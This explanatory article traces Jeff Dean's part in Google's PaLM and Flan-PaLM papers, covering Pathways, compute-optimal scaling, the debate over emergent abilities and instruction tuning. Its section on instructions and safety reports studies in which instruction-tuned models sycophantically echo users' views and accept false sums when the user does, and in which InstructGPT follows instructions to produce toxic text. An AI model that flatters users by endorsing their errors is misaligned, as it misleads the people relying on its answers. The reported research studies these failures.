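# Jeff Dean and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM papers of 2022

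## What are the two papers, and what was Jeff Dean's part in them?

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) and Flan-PaLM are large language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Google researchers presented them in two papers in 2022. "PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways" came out in April and described a model with 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a neural network's size. "Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models" followed later that year, and Google presented it on its research blog on November 29. For this paper, researchers trained existing models, including PaLM, a little further on tasks phrased as instructions, and Flan-PaLM is the resulting version of PaLM.

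Jeff Dean, who then ran Google Research, was a co-author of both papers. He joined Google in mid-1999, according to *Jeffrey Dean*, his profile on the company's research site, and much of his early work there was on the systems behind the search engine. In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, the company's neural network research team. In April 2023 Google merged that team with DeepMind, the AI company it had bought in 2014. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an effort to keep from falling behind. According to Fortune (2024), Dean became chief scientist after the merger, reporting to chief executive Sundar Pichai. He also became one of the leaders of Gemini, the family of models that followed PaLM.

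Dean no longer works at Google. In August 2026, Pichai told staff in a memo that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation with his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google published the memo as part of Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The company is called Discovery Loop, and Google is an investor, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Ghemawat is also credited on PaLM, and Quoc Le, another of Dean's partners at Discovery Loop, is in the list of credits that covers Flan-PaLM.

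### How a language model learns, and how people use it

Dean worked on predicting the next word long before neural networks were good at it. In 2007 Google's translation team was counting how often every five-word sequence occurred in about two trillion words of text. Dean told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a podcast interview from February 2025, that he spent two or three months fitting those counts into the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to translate a sentence from a night to roughly a tenth of a second. A program can use such counts to predict a fifth word from the four before it, but when the exact sequence never occurred in the text, it can only guess from shorter sequences.

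A neural network replaces the table with a calculation. It takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next, even if nobody has written that text before. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model's designers choose how to divide text into tokens. PaLM's designers split numbers into single digits, so "540" is three tokens.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, and it repeats one step an enormous number of times. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred, so confident mistakes get large penalties. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the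 direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. PaLM's text came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code, according to Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model.

A pretrained model continues text, so the simplest way to use it is to write an opening whose natural continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the new problem. These examples steer the prediction without changing the model's parameters. Narang and Chowdhery credit OpenAI's GPT-3 with first showing that this could work well without large amounts of data for each task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also include the intermediate working, and the model then tends to write out its own working before it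 answers.

The weakness of prompting is that the user has to know how to do it. A pretrained model given a bare request may repeat the question or drift off topic, because plenty of text on the web does the same. The remedy is to resume training briefly on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. When the examples are many different tasks written as instructions, the process is called instruction tuning, and the hope is that the model will also follow kinds of instructions it never saw in training. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, Google's post on Flan-PaLM, present it as a way to improve a model and make it easier to use without another giant training run.

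### What Dean wanted to build

In October 2021, six months before PaLM, Dean described a rather different kind of model in a Google blog post, *Introducing Pathways*. He made three complaints there about the AI of the time.

One was that engineers trained most models from scratch to do a single job, which Dean compared to forgetting how to balance every time you learn a new physical skill. He wanted one model that could do thousands or millions of tasks and use what it learned from each to get better at the others. For instance, a model that had learned to predict elevation from aerial photographs might use that knowledge to predict where floodwater would go.

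He also objected that most models took in only text, only images or only speech. Dean wanted the network to have the same internal response to the written word "leopard", the sound of someone saying it and a video of a leopard running.

The last complaint was that models were "dense and inefficient". A dense model uses all its parameters on every input, however easy the input is. In a sparse model, many of the layers contain a set of separate sub-networks, usually called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 100 experts and the router picks two, 98 percent of the expert parameters are unused for that token. The model can therefore grow very large without a proportional increase in computation.

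Dean had decent evidence for sparsity, though some of it was weaker than the rest. He pointed out that two of Google's sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer, used less than a tenth of the energy one would expect of dense models of similar size. Comparing models by size favors sparse ones, since most of their parameters are idle at any moment. Three months later he offered a better comparison, based on what the models can do. In *Themes from 2021 and Beyond*, Dean (2022) reported that Google's sparse model GLaM beat the dense GPT-3 on average across 29 benchmarks, with a third of the energy to train and half the computation to run.

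Another argument for sparse models bears directly on the idea of one model for everything. A dense model that learns many tasks at once often does worse than separate models would, and one that learns them in sequence tends to lose the earlier ones. *LIMoE* (2022), a Google Research post on a sparse model for several kinds of input, argues that experts reduce both problems because they can specialize. A drawback of sparse models is that every expert takes up memory, even when the router doesn't select it.

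### What PaLM took from Pathways

Google used the name "Pathways" for both the vision and a related piece of software that runs one computation across thousands of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, every chip runs the same program in step on its own share of the data, which suits dense models. A model with many irregular branches would need different chips to do different things at different times. Dean and his colleagues designed the software to allow that while still running conventional models at full speed. In the summary of the Pathways systems paper on his profile page, they report that the software matched the best existing systems on 2,048 TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

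PaLM was the first large-scale use of the software. Google trained it on 6,144 chips, divided between two clusters called pods. Each pod trained its own copy of the model on its own share of the text, and the two then combined their updates, a method called data parallelism. The chips inside each pod also divided the model among themselves, which is called model parallelism. Dean had tried versions of both methods in his undergraduate thesis in 1990, on a machine with 32 processors. He told Patel that he had naively expected 32 to be enough, but that neural networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power.

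PaLM ran on the Pathways software but achieved only part of the Pathways vision. It went a good way toward the goal of a single model for many tasks, since Google's researchers tested it on hundreds, from answering questions to repairing code. But all of those tasks were in text. PaLM was also dense, meaning it used all 540 billion parameters for every token, a design Dean had complained about in October.

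Narang and Chowdhery openly called the dense design a "well-studied, well-established recipe", left "novel architectural choices" to later models, and claimed only that PaLM "brings us closer to the Pathways vision". That seems a fair description. They may have kept the model conventional because they were already trying out new software at a record scale, though they do not give that reason.

Google added the missing parts later, in Gemini. In the February 2025 interview, Dean described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse model but was not satisfied with it, because the experts were all the same size, the paths through the network merged again too quickly, and Google was "not making use of some of its capabilities yet", meaning those of the Pathways software. By 2026 he sounded more content. He said on a Google podcast, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and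 what's next*, that all three ideas were present in the current Gemini models.

### What Dean did on each paper

Dean seems to have contributed to PaLM in two ways, of which his work on the software is better documented. He describes himself on his profile page as "one of the original designers and implementers" of Pathways, and Google could not have trained PaLM the way it did without Pathways or something like it.

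The other is guidance. The acknowledgments in Google's announcement name 60 members of the PaLM team besides the two people who signed the post, then thank five advisors to the project, including Dean. His own accounts fit with that. On the profile page, which lists the paper among his publications, he writes only that he "worked on the PaLM language model work", and on the 2026 podcast he recalled "helping steer projects around Pathways, PaLM, and PaLM 2". None of this shows whether he chose PaLM's size, picked its training data or wrote any particular passage of the paper, so it would be wrong to call PaLM "Dean's model".

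There is much less evidence about Dean's part in Flan-PaLM. Wei and Tay signed the post, and Dean's name comes near the end of a list of almost forty collaborators. The list doesn't separate those who worked on Flan-PaLM from those who worked on the post's other paper, which covers a different way of improving PaLM with a little extra training. Dean's profile page does not mention Flan-PaLM, but this proves little because the page is a selection and he refers readers elsewhere for a complete list of his papers. He was a co-author, but there is no good basis for saying more about his role.

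This matters for anyone who wants to quote the papers as Dean's opinion. When dozens of people write a paper, a few of them draft each part, others edit it, and most of the rest read it with varying care. Putting your name on it means that you stand behind the work as a whole and had no objection strong enough to make you withdraw, but you may still disagree with individual sentences. As head of Google Research, Dean could presumably have had a sentence changed. But people tolerate a lot in a paper with more than sixty authors, so his silence is evidence only that he could accept the sentence.

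Dean argued for sparse models that handle more than text in October 2021 and again in January 2022, when he wrote that research on sparsity was "only scratching the surface". PaLM is a dense model that handles only text, so inferring his views from his co-authorship of that paper could mislead.

Posts that Dean signed alone are better evidence, because he chose the argument and is responsible for it. But he signed the January 2022 post as a senior vice president, "on behalf of the entire Google Research community", and it is partly a showcase for the company's work. It deserves more trust on technical questions than on how carefully Google handles its models, because there he was representing his employer. His technical views, including his view of scale, have also stayed much the same across posts and interviews over several years. The notes to Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*,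 an interview from February 2026, sum up his long-held rule as "bigger model, more data, better results". They add that scaling was never blind, and that better hardware, software and model designs had to multiply its effect.

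## What did PaLM show about making models larger?

Google trained PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each on the same 780 billion tokens of text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey with Dean among its sixteen authors, covers all three. Keeping the data fixed makes the effect of size easier to see, because the largest model's better scores can't come from extra text. It also means the comparison can't show what training on more text would have done.

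The 6,144 chips that trained the largest model did 57.8 percent of the arithmetic they could have done at full speed, a measure called hardware utilization. Narang and Chowdhery call this the highest figure yet for a language model of that scale. Part of it came from a change to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in which attention layers pass information between tokens and feedforward layers process each token separately. PaLM computes the two side by side instead of one after the other. Biderman (2022), in *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model*, was pleased to recognize the idea from EleutherAI, the open research collective she belonged to.

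In April 2022, Google reported that the largest PaLM did better than earlier models, including GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English tasks, such as answering questions and completing sentences. Google also tested it on 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 tasks for testing language models. With five solved examples in the prompt, PaLM's average score was higher than that of people who tried the same tasks. PaLM could still have done worse than them on many individual tasks, and beating the average person doesn't show that it could match an expert.

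PaLM's lead over the previous best was smaller in arithmetic. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, and PaLM solved 58 percent of them with chain-of-thought prompting and eight worked examples. The previous best was 55 percent, from a GPT-3 model that was trained further on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator, with a separate program to check its answers. Narang and Chowdhery put the average for children aged 9 to 12 at 60 percent. They suspect that PaLM was helped by splitting numbers into single digits, a method unrelated to the model's size.

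*Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Dean, 2023) reports that Google's Minerva scored 78.5 percent on the same test later in 2022. Minerva was PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text and a better way of choosing among its answers. It still had 540 billion parameters, so the 20-point gain did not come from making the model larger.

In the same post, Dean called PaLM "additional evidence" that larger models trained on more text can be much more capable. The results support this modest claim. PaLM had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens, and did better on almost every task. But Dean didn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of data, and in 2022 a lot of money depended on how much to spend on each.

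### Was PaLM too large for its data?

Days before Google announced PaLM, researchers at DeepMind published a study of how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of compute, trained models of several sizes with it, and looked for the lowest loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions. Very small models had too few parameters to make use of all the text they were trained on, while very large ones used up the compute before they had been trained on enough text. The best size lay in between, and it grew with the amount of compute.

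They also fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too little text, and they shrink as N and D grow. If one of these terms is already small, shrinking it further hardly helps, and it is better to use the compute to reduce the other.

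All their methods led to roughly the same rule, that the number of tokens should double whenever the number of parameters does. OpenAI researchers had earlier favored size much more heavily. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, while the DeepMind rule gives about 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how the training runs were scheduled. Training programs adjust the parameters in smaller and smaller steps as a run goes on, and the OpenAI researchers used the same schedule for every run. They then judged shorter training by the middle of a long run, before the steps had become small, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

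DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60 percent.

Neither company published the following calculation for PaLM. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs about 6ND FLOP. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, D = 20N and the compute is 120N², so PaLM's compute could have trained a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens.

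| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Same compute as PaLM, by the rule of 20 | 145 billion | 2.9 trillion | 20 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

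By this estimate, PaLM was almost four times too large for the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times the compute Google used for PaLM.

PaLM's wins over Chinchilla aren't evidence against this estimate, because PaLM had more than four times the compute. A fair test would be a model with 145 billion parameters, trained on more text of the kind PaLM used. The estimate also extrapolates the rule a long way, since DeepMind had only two comparable models at large scale. But DeepMind noticed a slight curve in its data, which suggests that the best size for a large budget may be even smaller than the rule implies.

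PaLM showed that a larger model with more data is better than a smaller one with less, though it was probably an inefficient way to show this. Clark (2022) made the same criticism within days in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 291*, pointing out that a model like PaLM could be stronger with substantially more data.

Developers have since gone well past the rule of 20. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the rule's amount, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes. This makes sense for a model that many people will use, because the rule minimizes only the cost of training, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

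### Was PaLM better than the trend predicted?

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) compared PaLM's scores with forecasts from curves that Finnveden had fitted to the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions. On average, PaLM was right on the trend, but it was above it on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, and below it on answering questions and filling in missing words.

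Finnveden did not put much weight on the average, because it counts every benchmark equally and some are much better than others. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so he also had to guess its position on the graph using the OpenAI scaling laws that DeepMind had just called into question. His most interesting caveat was that GPT-3 was two years old and Google said it had improved its methods. If better methods account for some of PaLM's score, the contribution of scale was below the trend.

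Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM's average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks rose "log-linearly" with size, meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. They took this as a sign that the gains had not yet leveled off. But PaLM came in only three sizes. Biderman, reading the paper as it came out, asked whether anyone had studied the value of drawing straight lines through three data points, and called the practice "extremely suspicious". Her doubt is reasonable, because any two points lie on a line, so only the third can show whether the trend is straight, and a curve that is starting to flatten can look straight over such a short range. Google's plot is decent evidence that scores were still rising at 540 billion parameters, but it gives little support for predictions about a model with five trillion.

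### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Even if the average score rose reliably with model size, you could not predict from it what a larger model can do. A model might fail each of 50 tasks completely below a certain size, which differs by task, and do it perfectly above that size. If those sizes are spread out evenly, the average rises steadily even though the score on every task jumps.

Something like this happens during training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks how strongly models prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the models improved on different points of grammar at different times.

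Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which performance jumped between smaller and larger models. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a typical graph, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size. GPT-3's developers had wondered whether the cause was the network's design or its training task, and suggested trying a different kind of model. PaLM kept the same basic design, but its score rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

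Other results in the survey make size look less important. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, even though PaLM was trained with slightly less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and splitting numbers into digits may explain the difference. The smaller PaLM was also trained on 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-3, consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation to train smaller models on more data.

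Dean discussed emergence in his January 2023 post, writing that models "suddenly show large jumps" once "a critical amount of learning has happened". "Amount of learning" turned out to be a better choice of words than "size". He also wondered what further training would make possible.

### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the main challenge in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that models improve smoothly and that the jumps result from how researchers score the models.

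Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is p^5. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from 3 percent to 17 to 59, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump on a graph. The average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

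Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. When they scored answers by the number of wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test problems, they found that the small models had been slightly better than chance, which the original tests were too short to detect. They also found that over 92 percent of a list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exactly correct string and the other giving a multiple-choice answer full credit or none. That percentage means less if most of the tasks use those metrics anyway. They could not run these tests on PaLM because Google had not made the model or its outputs public.

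Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, they found that the probability of the right answer was improving even though the scores didn't show it. They thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, since jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose between options. But choosing is all-or-nothing too, and when Schaeffer and colleagues switched several of those tasks to a score based on the model's probabilities, the jumps of LaMDA, another Google model, went away.

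But people can't always learn what they want to know from a smooth curve under a different metric. If you need the answer to a sum, getting four out of five digits right is useless. Even if strict scoring is a bad way to study how a network learns, it may be the right way to find out when the network becomes useful or dangerous.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then found jumps that remained when the metric changed. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, GSM8K and the Chinese counterparts of both, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the two multiple-choice exams, the researchers found the same turning point when they measured the probability of the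 correct answer and when they applied the probability-based score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used.

They also found that models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. This fits with Chinchilla. A model can reach a given loss with many parameters or with a lot of text, and its abilities seem to depend on the loss. On this view, PaLM's jump on Word in Context did not require 540 billion parameters, and a smaller model trained on more text might have made it too. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these researchers' text and tokens, so we can't use it to find PaLM's thresholds.

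Research since then has mostly moved to a middle position. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which would be hard to attribute to scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect a real change in how the network works.

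Forecasting looks somewhat more hopeful than it did in 2022. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between prediction error and benchmark scores across 31 models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that different models reach a fixed score on various tasks in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.86. The order depends a good deal on the threshold, though, because the correlation drops to 0.53 when the threshold is half of each model's own best score. Knowing the usual order is helpful, but it doesn't show how low prediction error must fall before the next ability appears.

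### What Dean has said since

PaLM and Chinchilla came from two labs that had the same owner but had reached different views on how to spend compute. The labs duplicated work, and Google merged them a year later. A commenter on Finnveden's post complained that DeepMind might have let its sister lab waste millions of dollars of chip time, and quoted an unnamed Google employee who said that staff learned of such work from Twitter, but this is only gossip.

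Dean still believes in scale, as his rule about bigger models and more data shows, but he now talks more about the resources needed to run models than about their size. In a 2026 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, he said that models had taken on complex tasks faster than he expected and that some systems could work on a problem for days or weeks. *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, describes his view that the next bottleneck is the hardware that runs finished models. Dean said in the interview that fetching a number from a chip's memory takes about a thousand times as much energy as multiplying it. A dense model like PaLM has to fetch all of its parameters for every token it writes, which is efficient only when the chips serve many requests at once.

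## What did Flan-PaLM show about training models to follow instructions?

Flan-PaLM grew out of a Google experiment from the year before. GPT-3 worked well when the prompt included solved examples, but did much worse without them on tasks like reading comprehension. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was because prompts without examples are too unlike the text used in pretraining. They further trained a 137-billion-parameter model on written instructions and named the result FLAN.

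They trained the model on 62 public datasets that researchers had built for separate tasks, such as translating sentences or telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that described the task in words, like "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether one was positive or negative.

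The researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, and counted a task as unseen only if the training data included nothing from its cluster, so they trained a separate version of FLAN for each cluster they tested. When neither model had solved examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples.

The model did much worse on new tasks when the researchers trained it on the same tasks but left out the instructions or replaced them with the dataset's name. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which pretraining already teaches. It also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

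### From 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks

Google made the collection far larger for Flan-PaLM. In *The Flan Collection*, a later Google study of the training data, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) count 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. The collection combines FLAN's data with two other public sets, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adds dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning.

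Google's other change was to the prompts. Earlier projects had mostly trained models either on instructions alone or on prompts with solved examples. Google used both, and included a chain of thought in some of the answers. The table shows one made-up question in these formats.

| Format | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Answer the question. Maya has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left? | 19 |
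| Instruction, with chain of thought | Answer the question and explain each step. Maya has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left? | 3 boxes of 8 make 24 pencils. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19. |
| Solved example | Answer the question. A shop has 5 bags of 6 apples and sells 10 apples. How many are left? 20. Maya has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left? | 19 |
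| Solved example, with chain of thought | Answer the question and explain each step. A shop has 5 bags of 6 apples and sells 10 apples. How many are left? 5 bags of 6 make 30 apples. 30 − 10 = 20. The answer is 20. Maya has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left? | 3 boxes of 8 make 24 pencils. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19. |

The model then learns to predict the desired answer, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. Google also varied the layout, for example by putting the instruction before or after the examples and by listing or omitting the options in a multiple-choice question.

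### What more tasks and more parameters did

Google tuned PaLM at all three sizes and with different numbers of tasks, then tested the models on four sets of questions that were not in the training data: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), TyDiQA and MGSM. BBH's creators selected 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human score, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). TyDiQA tests question answering in a range of languages, and MGSM tests multi-step math in several languages. Wei and Tay report that the average score over the four rose with both the number of parameters and the number of tuning tasks.

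Small models also benefited, unlike in 2021. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, found that Flan-PaLM beat PaLM at every size on three sets of medical questions. On one set, the version with 8 billion parameters gained more than 30 percent. The difference from 2021 may be due to the larger collection or to the testing, since Singhal and colleagues' prompts included solved examples and those in the 2021 tests of small models did not.

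The "unseen" test tasks were also less new to the model than they had been in 2021. Flan-PaLM had not trained on the MMLU questions, but it had trained on plenty of other multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain could have come from practice with the format. The gain is still useful to anyone who wants answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model can carry out a new kind of instruction.

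Instruction tuning the largest PaLM took only 0.2 percent of the compute used in pretraining, or roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP if pretraining took 2.5 × 10^24. This figure covers only the compute needed to improve an existing model like PaLM.

### U-PaLM and the record on MMLU

Wei and Tay's post also covered a second improvement that took little compute. Pretraining had taught PaLM only to continue a text from left to right. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, trained it further on a mixture of tasks, using 1.3 billion tokens from its original data and adding about 0.16 percent to the training compute. In half of the examples it continued a text as before, but could now read the opening in both directions. In the rest it filled in gaps, some a few tokens long and others much longer.

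The resulting model, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of 26 language tasks. When the researchers applied the method to a copy of PaLM from partway through pretraining, it matched the finished PaLM with less than half the compute. They point out that PaLM had seen few tokens for its size and could still improve, which fits the criticism that it was too large for its data. The method also produced some "emergent" abilities in smaller models. For example, a U-PaLM with only 8 billion parameters did well above chance on a test of detecting sarcasm.

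Google then instruction-tuned U-PaLM. The resulting model, Flan-U-PaLM, scored 75.4 percent on MMLU, a record at the time. In March, Hoffmann and colleagues had reported about 67.5 percent for Chinchilla.

Instruction tuning doesn't account for the whole difference. Flan-U-PaLM started from a model trained with more than four times Chinchilla's compute, and it had the gap-filling stage too. Google also used self-consistency, in which a model writes several chains of thought for each question and the most common final answer counts. According to Singhal and colleagues, self-consistency with 11 attempts per question raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam by more than 7 percent, though it lowered the score on another medical test. Comparisons between PaLM and Flan-PaLM at the same size are better evidence about instruction tuning than the record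 is.

### Which ingredients mattered?

Longpre and colleagues took the recipe apart using T5, an older Google model, in a version with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on the full collection, then removed one ingredient at a time. These are the scores on MMLU, in percent:

| Training data | Bare instruction in the test prompt | Solved examples in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 50.3 | 52.4 |
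| No chain of thought | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| No prompts with solved examples | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| No inverted tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |

An inverted task gives the model the answer and asks for the question. In the example above, the model might have to write a word problem whose answer is 19. Removing these tasks did the most damage on MMLU but made almost no difference on tasks the model had trained on, possibly because inversion forces the model to read the instruction. If a film review always comes with a request for a verdict, the model can answer correctly without reading the request.

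Training on prompts with solved examples improved results on prompts without them, and vice versa. Including solved examples in just 5 percent of the training prompts could greatly improve results on bare instructions. The researchers had expected a trade-off between the two kinds of prompts, especially in small models.

Balancing matters because the number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety. Super-Natural Instructions contains about 1,550 of the 1,836 tasks, but Google gave it only a quarter of the weight in training. When Longpre and colleagues dropped it from an evenly weighted mixture, the MMLU score fell by half a point. Dropping the part of P3 that did not overlap with FLAN's data lowered the score by 2.6 points. Scores on new tasks kept rising as the number of training tasks grew to the full 1,836 for all but the smallest T5, but the researchers warn that adding more may not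 bring the same gains without attention to diversity and quality.

A comparison with Meta's OPT-IML supports the same conclusion. An estimated 94 percent of its tasks were also in the Flan collection, yet its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored slightly lower on MMLU than the T5 model with 3 billion. The two models had different designs and pretraining, so the way the tasks were prepared can't explain the whole difference.

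### Instructions, preferences and safety

Most of the Flan tasks have a reference answer, but many things people ask for, like a short story, have no single right answer. OpenAI had developed another method that suits these requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to write responses that the second model would score highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

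OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the 2021 FLAN data. Contractors preferred this model's responses to those of a baseline, GPT-3 trained only on the written demonstrations, about 30 percent of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to the baseline's 73 percent of the time. The test favored InstructGPT, which had also been trained on prompts from OpenAI's customers and judgments from its contractors. But the customers' requests help explain the result. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and only about 6 percent were for classification or for answering questions from a given text, which are common tasks in academic datasets. Training on preferences also made InstructGPT worse on some academic tests. Mixing pretraining text back in recovered much of the loss, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two tests of reading comprehension.

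A high test score doesn't show that a model's answers are safe to act on. Flan-PaLM got 67.6 percent on the medical licensing questions, more than 17 points above the previous best. Singhal and colleagues then had clinicians judge its longer answers to 140 questions of the kind patients ask. The clinicians rated 29.7 percent of the answers as potentially harmful, compared with 5.7 percent of answers written by other clinicians. Only one clinician rated each answer, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Choosing among four options doesn't test whether a model leaves out a warning or adds something false. A small amount of further tuning on medical examples cut the share of potentially harmful answers to 5.9 percent.

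Instruction tuning can also make a model more likely to agree with its user. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, asked PaLM and Flan-PaLM for opinions on contested questions after telling them what the user thought. The tuned model with 8 billion parameters repeated the user's view 26 percent more often than the untuned one. Larger models also repeated it more often than smaller ones. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM almost always rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept them if the user did. The researchers suggest that the models never learned from their training data to tell an opinion from an instruction. Extra training on claims whose truth didn't depend on the user's view mostly stopped the larger models from accepting the false sums, and reduced agreement on contested questions by up to 10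 percent.

Following instructions is also risky when the model fully understands them. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually "follow the user's instruction, even if that could lead to harm". When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The Flan benchmarks tested whether a model can follow instructions, but not whether it should follow a particular one.

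### How much instruction data does a model need?

Google kept Flan-PaLM private, but it gave T5 the same training and released the resulting models as Flan-T5. Longpre and Roberts (2023) announced the release of the data and methods in a Google post also titled *The Flan Collection*. These releases probably helped other researchers more than the MMLU record did. Researchers could run the smaller Flan-T5 models themselves, and *POSQA* (2023) used them to test whether language models can compare the sizes of objects. Flan-T5 was also a better starting point than T5 for training a model to do a single task, because it learned faster and usually ended up more accurate.

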